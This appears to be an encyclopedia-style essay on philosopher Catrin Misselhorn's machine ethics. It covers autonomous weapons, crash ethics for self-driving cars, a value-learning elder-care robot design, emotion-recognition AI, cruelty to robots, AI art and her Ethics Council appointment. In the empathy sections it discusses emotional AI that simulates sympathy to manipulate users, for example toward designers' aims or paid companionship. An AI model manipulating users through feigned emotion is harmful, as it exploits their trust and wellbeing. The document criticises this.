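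The issue therefore depends on whether soldiers ever have a duty to kill, and Misselhorn argues that they do not. Arkin would let his machine kill only when it is obliged to, and he seems to derive this obligation from the killing being both permissible and militarily necessary. But military necessity comes in degrees (Arkin distinguishes five), and destroying one enemy convoy is unlikely to decide a war. A duty based on military necessity would also have to come in degrees, but Misselhorn holds that duties are unconditional. She concludes that killing in war is at most permitted. It is therefore also permissible not to kill, and a human being must make that choice and take responsibility for it.

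This last argument connects the other two, but it has two weak points. First, a duty can begin at a threshold even if the facts behind it vary by degree. A drowning child may be in more or less danger, but beyond some point I have to help. Second, if there may be a duty to kill the robber to save the hostage, there may equally be a duty to kill a soldier who is about to massacre villagers. Misselhorn would have to show why war is different, or limit her conclusion to attacks that do not directly protect anyone.

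Leveringhaus has since become more cautious. In a survey of the standard objections, he finds that some of them don't distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, and he bases his own objection on the fact that autonomous weapons' behaviour is currently hard to predict. Unlike Misselhorn's objection, his would no longer apply if engineers made the weapons predictable.

### Self-driving cars

Misselhorn applies the same reasoning to cars. Suppose a car cannot stop in time and must hit either an old man or a small child. Critics often say that such cases will almost never happen. Misselhorn replies that rare cases test our principles, and that people also thought a nuclear disaster unlikely. She cites a 1992 case in which doctors in Erlangen, Germany, kept a brain-dead pregnant woman in intensive care for weeks to save the foetus. Hardly anyone will face that decision, but the case led to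 a fierce public debate.

To minimise the harm in a crash, programmers would have to assign a value to each possible victim. In *Roboterethik*, Misselhorn compares this to choosing targets for a weapon, because the car would then deliberately injure or kill the victim with the lower value. That could be right only if there were a duty to harm innocent people to prevent something worse, and such a duty is hard to reconcile with German law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, even if terrorists mean to use it as a weapon, because this would violate the passengers' human dignity.

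As a compromise, some lawyers propose that killing the innocent remains wrong but that there is still a duty to kill as few people as possible. Misselhorn objects that the victims of a wrong have a right to defend themselves. One person would then have a duty to do something that another has a right to prevent, which she thinks does not fit the unconditional nature of moral duties. But duties and rights may well conflict in this way. A guard who believes on good evidence that a prisoner is guilty may have a duty to hold him, and the prisoner, if innocent, may still have a right to escape.

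A larger difficulty is that every car needs some rule for the moment before a crash. Always braking and staying in lane is also a rule, and the manufacturer can foresee roughly whom it will endanger. Misselhorn rejects a random choice as disrespectful of human life. She also warns that a company could favour its cars' passengers through technical settings without calling this a moral decision. Her second principle clearly forbids ranking victims by age or usefulness, but what it allows instead is much less clear, and she concludes that fully autonomous driving may have to wait for an answer.

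### A care robot that learns its user's values

Care is the field in which Misselhorn recommends a moral machine. In her talk *Programmierte Moral* (2018), she asked how often and how insistently a care system should remind someone to eat, drink or take medicine, and when it should alert the family if someone has not moved for a while. In answer, she published a design for a software module in two closely related papers, "A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot" (2019) and "Artificial Systems with Moral Capacities?", which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020.

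She developed it as an alternative to the work of Susan and Michael Anderson, who had designed a care system around three principles from medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, promote her welfare and do her no harm. The Andersons took their moral judgements from professional ethicists. Misselhorn doubts that ethics has experts in the way other subjects do, and thinks we should ask the people concerned. She also finds three principles too coarse, since they leave out privacy and dignity and do not separate physical health from mental well-being. She objects mainly that the system applies the same rules to every patient.

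The Andersons' approach is "top-down", which means that programmers supply general principles and the software applies them to cases. A "bottom-up" system learns from examples without fixed principles. Misselhorn would keep such systems in the laboratory, because nobody can reliably predict what they will do or reconstruct why they did it. Her own design is a hybrid, with a fixed list of values whose weights the system learns from its user. It would take four steps:

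1. Researchers interview old people about what matters to them in care. They sort the answers with the help of Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, a theory of what human beings need to be able to do and be in order to live well.
2. They write short scenarios in which these values conflict, for example privacy and health when a system could send medical data to a hospital all day.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form that the software can process.
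4. The new owner chooses between options in a series of scenarios, and the system builds a profile of how she ranks her values. It goes on adjusting the profile as she comments on its decisions.

A woman of 85 who lives alone might refuse her evening tablet. Misselhorn describes the conflict in such a case as one between self-determination and the risk to health. If the woman ranked her independence first during training and worried little about accidents, the system would remind her discreetly and then leave her in peace. For a neighbour who fears that something will happen to him, it would repeat the reminder and might inform a doctor. Both could then tell the system whether it had reacted properly.

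A ranking of values may be enough for a vitamin pill, but it does not settle what the system should do about insulin, where silence could kill. Keeping quiet respects the first of Misselhorn's principles but comes close to breaking the second. She can answer that the woman made the decision and the machine only carried it out, much as an artificial limb carries out a movement. Partly for this reason, she wants the system only for people who can still make basic decisions about their lives and who need care at home because they are physically frail. She adds that nobody should have to accept a care robot and that it should not leave people lonely.

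Her answer holds only if the profile shows what the woman really wants. Misselhorn knows that it may not, because some old people feel useless and come to believe they do not deserve treatment. To address this, she proposes discussing values with old people in interviews and focus groups. That may improve the general list, but the machine forms the woman's individual profile while she is alone with it. If she refuses her tablets because she has lost hope, the system could treat this as a wish for independence and learn to remind her less often.

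In her 2019 paper, Misselhorn called the four steps a roadmap and wrote that such an approach "has not yet been realized". The paper contains no interview results, working program or trial with users. In the interview with DWIH New York around the time of her move to Göttingen in April 2019, she said that there were prototypes of moral machines in care and in weapons, but none on the market. She was still "dreaming of" her own system, and in 2022 she continued to describe it as a conceptual design.

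## Göttingen since 2019: books on empathy and art, and public offices

In April 2019 Misselhorn moved from Stuttgart to a professorship of philosophy in Göttingen. The post has an emphasis on theoretical philosophy, according to the University of Göttingen's *Professur für Philosophie mit Schwerpunkt Theoretische Philosophie*. In Germany, theoretical philosophy covers the study of knowledge, mind, language and science, while ethics counts as practical philosophy. Misselhorn specialises in machine ethics, but many of her questions about machines are theoretical, such as whether a machine can act, feel or be an author.

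Misselhorn published two more books with Reclam, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie* ("Artificial Intelligence and Empathy", 2021) and *Künstliche Intelligenz – das Ende der Kunst?* ("Artificial Intelligence – the End of Art?", 2023). They form a trilogy with *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*. She describes the trilogy's common subject as the place of artificial systems between human beings and ordinary things.

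### Machines that detect and imitate feelings

The 2021 book is about affective computing, technology that recognises, simulates or responds to human emotions. Misselhorn adopts Sherry Turkle's term "relational artifact" for machines that simulate an emotional or social exchange. Unlike a teddy bear, which a child can also love, a relational artifact approaches its user unprompted, behaves as if it had moods and needs, and reacts to the user's response.

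Emotion recognition systems may use a camera to record the face, a microphone to record the voice, or a wristband to record the pulse. Software can also look for emotional meaning in a person's words. Developers typically train a program on examples that people have labelled, such as faces marked "angry" or "afraid", and the program then assigns the most probable label to a new case. The label is a guess from outward signs, which can have more than one cause. Someone may smile out of embarrassment, and a fast pulse may come from fear or from climbing stairs.

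Misselhorn objects more to the intrusion than to the errors, and better software would not remove the intrusion. She told the psychotherapist Heinicke (2024), in *Wir brauchen ein Subjekt als Gegenüber* ("We Need a Subject Facing Us"), that patients' own descriptions of their situation are part of who they are. In her view, a therapist who confronts a patient with a program's assessment of how they "really" feel treats the patient like a machine.

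Recognising an emotion is not yet empathy. Misselhorn sets three conditions for genuine empathy in an essay from 2024, The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*:

1. **Congruence.** The person who empathises feels what it is like to have the other's emotion in that situation.
2. **Asymmetry.** She has the emotion only because the other has it, and it suits the other's situation better than her own. Parents who are both delighted by their child's progress share a joy, but they are not empathising with each other.
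3. **Other-awareness.** She is at least dimly aware that the feeling concerns somebody else. A child who cries because another child is crying may lack this awareness and has then only caught the emotion, like a cold.

Misselhorn argues that machines fail the condition of congruence because they do not know what it is like to feel anything. She compares them to the popular image of a psychopath, who reads other people's emotions and imitates sympathy in order to manipulate them. But a machine's purposes come from its designers, who may want drivers to stay calm, employees to work harder or voters to choose a particular candidate.

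She takes for granted that no artificial system feels anything. Philosophers who think that consciousness depends only on how a system processes information would want an argument for this. She may not mean the claim to cover all future machines, since Samuel and Schmiljun (2021), in their review of the book for *AI & Society*, report that she does not rule out machines one day becoming more human than we are.

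The definition also implies that nobody can empathise with a robot, since it requires that the other really has the emotion. Yet in the same essay Misselhorn writes that people commonly do. Her 2009 definition avoids this problem because it allows for imagined emotions.

### Comfort from a machine

Misselhorn acknowledges that people have rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic than those of medical staff in some health settings. Some psychologists think how people perceive the replies matters more than what the machine feels. *In praise of empathic AI* starts from the recipients of empathy, who want someone to understand and care for them. Human empathy is genuine, but people tire of giving it and often withhold it from strangers, whereas AI seems to express it reliably and impartially. The risk is that unconditional support makes people self-centred. The Association for Psychological Science's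 *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* also warns that support without friction could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships.

Misselhorn bases her answer on respect. A person who is suffering has a claim to be heard by someone who can understand them, and whoever gives them a device instead treats them as an object, as if it made no difference whether anybody was listening. Misselhorn thinks that in close relationships, people who confide in a machine also treat themselves as objects, because they do not treat their own feelings as worth anyone's real attention.

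This criticism is convincing when applied to a care home that replaces its staff with devices, since the home owes its residents attention. It is less convincing when applied to someone who opens an app at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. People who keep a diary also confide in something that cannot hear them, and we do not usually think they degrade themselves.

Her practical advice is more moderate than the argument. She told Heinicke that therapy apps should not be used without a human therapist. She doubts they are safe even for "mild" cases, because what looks like a phobia may be depression. In 2024 she thought AI was poor at understanding such context. If an app gives harmful advice even though its developers meant well and the user did nothing wrong, there may again be a responsibility gap.

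An app could suggest a walk in neutral language. But if it has to simulate sympathy to work, Misselhorn considers it manipulative even when it helps, because people respond to the sympathy even though they know it is simulated. She is particularly critical of Replika, a chatbot that presents itself as a friend and charges for some functions, including erotic ones.

Misselhorn thinks developers are drawn to such products partly because they are easy to make. In the 1960s, users already felt understood by ELIZA, a very simple therapy program. She would have preferred more work on problems that people cannot solve well themselves. Since then, AI systems have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is closer to what she wanted.

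### Why cruelty to a robot may be wrong

In 2015 vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had been hitchhiking across the United States, and many people reacted as if someone had hurt a traveller. Misselhorn dealt with such reactions in *Is Empathy with Robots Morally Relevant?*, a chapter in *Emotional Machines* (2023), a collection that she edited with colleagues. Her argument in the essay for The Conversation has roughly this form:

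1. People feel empathy with robots that resemble humans or animals in certain ways, even when they know that the robots feel nothing.
2. Empathy is an important source of moral judgement, motivation and development.
3. Anyone who habitually abuses such robots damages her own capacity for empathy.
4. It is wrong to damage a capacity that is so important for morality.
5. So it is wrong to abuse such robots habitually.

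For the first premise, Misselhorn cites brain scans in which empathy with robots activated the same neural structures as empathy with people. The second premise does not require empathy to be indispensable to morality, and she leaves open whether someone could be moral without it. The fourth premise is implicit in her essay.

The abuse is wrong indirectly, because of what it does to the abuser and, through her, to other people. Kant argued in a similar way against cruelty to animals. Critics usually object that a dog's own pain ought to count, but this objection does not apply to a robot that feels no pain. Misselhorn concludes that a movement for robot rights would be premature. Her argument does not cover a single angry kick, or an engineer who pushes a robot over to test its balance.

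In her earlier essay on androids, Misselhorn treated indifference to an android as a sign that someone would respond badly to real suffering. Here, abusing robots is a cause of such responses. This improves the argument because it no longer condemns people who feel nothing for androids. But it also makes the third premise an empirical claim, and that premise is the weakest of the four. Surgeons learn to suppress some of their reactions in the operating theatre without becoming cruel at home, and people who abuse robots may be just as able to keep that behaviour from affecting how they treat people.

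A different kind of objection follows from *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh 2018). Coeckelbergh distrusts settling a robot's moral standing from a distance by examining its properties, and recommends first using philosophical and artistic work to understand the question. On this approach, Misselhorn concludes too quickly that a robot has no claims because it has no feelings, and treats our empathy only as a fact about ourselves when it might tell us something about how we should relate to robots.

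Misselhorn's own theory of empathy suggests the reply that empathy is a poor guide to who has moral claims. A rag doll may arouse more empathy than an octopus, although only the octopus can plausibly suffer. Samuel and Schmiljun want artificial life to be treated with respect if people ever create it, which is compatible with Misselhorn's view of present robots.

Misselhorn also asks whether we should build robots that arouse empathy at all, because she fears they could distort or even destroy our social practices if they became common. Her argument about cruelty gives another reason against building them, since mistreating a robot can damage a person's empathy only if the robot arouses it.

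### Art and aesthetic responsibility

In February 2025 Christie's held an auction in New York only of works made with AI, and artists protested in an open letter. Weber (2025) interviewed Misselhorn about the auction for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. She explains aesthetic responsibility, on which she bases her case against machine art in her 2023 book.

Viewers often can't tell whether a person or a program made a picture. The Berlin photographer Boris Eldagsen won first place in a World Photography Organisation competition with an AI-generated double portrait, then returned the prize and said he had only wanted to start a debate. Misselhorn agrees with him that whether viewers can tell the difference doesn't settle what art is. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* look just like a company's packaging for scouring pads, and Marcel Duchamp's urinal looks like any other urinal. They became art because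 artists put them in a museum, which changed how people thought about them. Misselhorn argues that a generated picture, like a urinal in a shop, may look exactly like a work of art without being one.

Misselhorn doesn't rely on originality either. In 2025 she doubted that AI could create entirely new art forms or styles, but many human artists don't do this, and a painter who imitates others is still the author of her own pictures because she bears aesthetic responsibility for them. The painter wants to make something for people to regard as a work of art, and she conceives how it should look, what genre it belongs to, and what it should show and express. She need not plan every detail, because her personality, talent and skill also shape the work as she makes it. Misselhorn says elsewhere that generative AI can make certain aesthetic decisions but cannot bear responsibility for the result.

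Weber raises the example of Renaissance masters, who gave their workshops rough instructions much as people now prompt a program. Misselhorn replies that authorship depended on the case. The master was the author if his assistants only carried out his idea, but they may have been joint authors if the assistants contributed substantially, and in both cases human beings were responsible.

The reply seems to help people who make pictures with AI, since someone who plans an image, tries hundreds of prompts and discards almost all the results appears to meet Misselhorn's conditions, at least in part. She accepts AI as an artist's tool and admires Heather Dewey-Hagborg, whose portrait sculptures, made from AI-supported analyses of genes, raise questions about genetic privacy. Her theory therefore excludes less than the comparison with the urinal suggests. It excludes pictures for which no human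 is responsible but doesn't specify how much a person must contribute.

The robot Ai-Da painted an oil portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing, which Sotheby's sold in 2024 for about 1.2 million euros. Misselhorn thinks the work of art was the performance, not the picture.

She describes looking at art as something like a friendship with the artist, which can reach across centuries and cultures. Mountains can also move us, but they are not art. Weber asks what she would do if a painting she had loved for years turned out to be made by an AI. She answers that she would leave it up if it only matched the sofa, but take it down if it had fascinated her as a work of art.

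Clive Bell, whose theory of aesthetic emotion she had examined earlier, would presumably have left the painting on the wall, because its form would not have changed. The comparison with friendship helps explain her answer, since someone who learned that a program had written years of letters from a friend would probably feel cheated, however good the letters were. The letters might still be well written, and the painting might still have some of what she valued in it.

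In 2025, Misselhorn mentioned badly drawn hands as a typical weakness of AI pictures, but said her argument did not depend on it. Image generators have since largely overcome this weakness.

The same theory applies to texts, so a machine-made poem would be literature only if somebody took responsibility for it as literature. Misselhorn gave Heinicke another reason for not using a chatbot for her own writing: she only works out her thoughts properly as she writes. That reason would hold even if the chatbot wrote better than she does.

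### Language models as moral advisers

The University of Göttingen lists "Ethics by Chat?" among her papers from 2023. This post for the philosophy blog *Praefaktisch* discusses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the context of machine ethics. Her other work gives several reasons to be cautious about taking moral advice from these models.

Misselhorn could accept a language model as a moral agent in a weak sense, as she had accepted the simpler chatbot for people in a mental crisis. But language models learn mainly from examples, and she wanted to keep such "bottom-up" systems in the laboratory. A public chatbot also advises millions of people who disagree about morality, while her care robot would follow the values of one user.

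Misselhorn's remarks about therapy suggest a further reason. When Heinicke proposed using AI to fill in diagnostic questionnaires, she asked whether thinking about the answers wasn't part of the therapy. Similarly, someone deciding whether to break a promise may learn more from working through the question than from reading an answer. This is an objection to a chatbot that only tells people what to do, but not to one that helps them find considerations they had missed.

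In 2023 language models mostly produced text for people to read. By late 2026 they also carried out long tasks as agents, so they could act on a poor moral judgement before anyone had a chance to question it.

### The Ethics Council and other offices

Misselhorn joined the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) on 1 December 2026. The council announced that the federal government had nominated her and that Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament (Bundestag), had appointed her. She succeeds Judith Simon, a philosopher and digital ethicist who had been one of the council's deputy chairs. Simon's membership was due to end on 30 June 2026 (German Ethics Council, 2026).

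The council began work in 2008 under a law passed the year before. It has 26 seats (German Ethics Council, 2024). The government nominates half of the members and the Bundestag the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them all. One seat was empty in November 2024 because the Bundestag had rejected the candidate of the far-right AfD. Members serve on a voluntary basis and can be reappointed once. Each term is four years, so a full first term for Misselhorn would last until the end of November 2030.

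By law, the council deals with ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, particularly in the life sciences. AI falls within this remit but is not its main focus. According to DRZE's *German Ethics Council*, the council's duties include informing the public, encouraging debate, writing opinions and recommendations for politicians and legislators, and working with similar bodies abroad.

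Misselhorn is also a member of the academy of sciences in Göttingen and of the supervisory board of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). In a statement KIT published with her profile, she says she serves on the board because technology will develop in a way that is good for people, society and democracy only if technical expertise and ethical competence are more closely connected. She wants to help make KIT a pioneer in connecting them. She told Heinicke that she often criticises natural scientists who think their scientific expertise also makes them experts on ethics.
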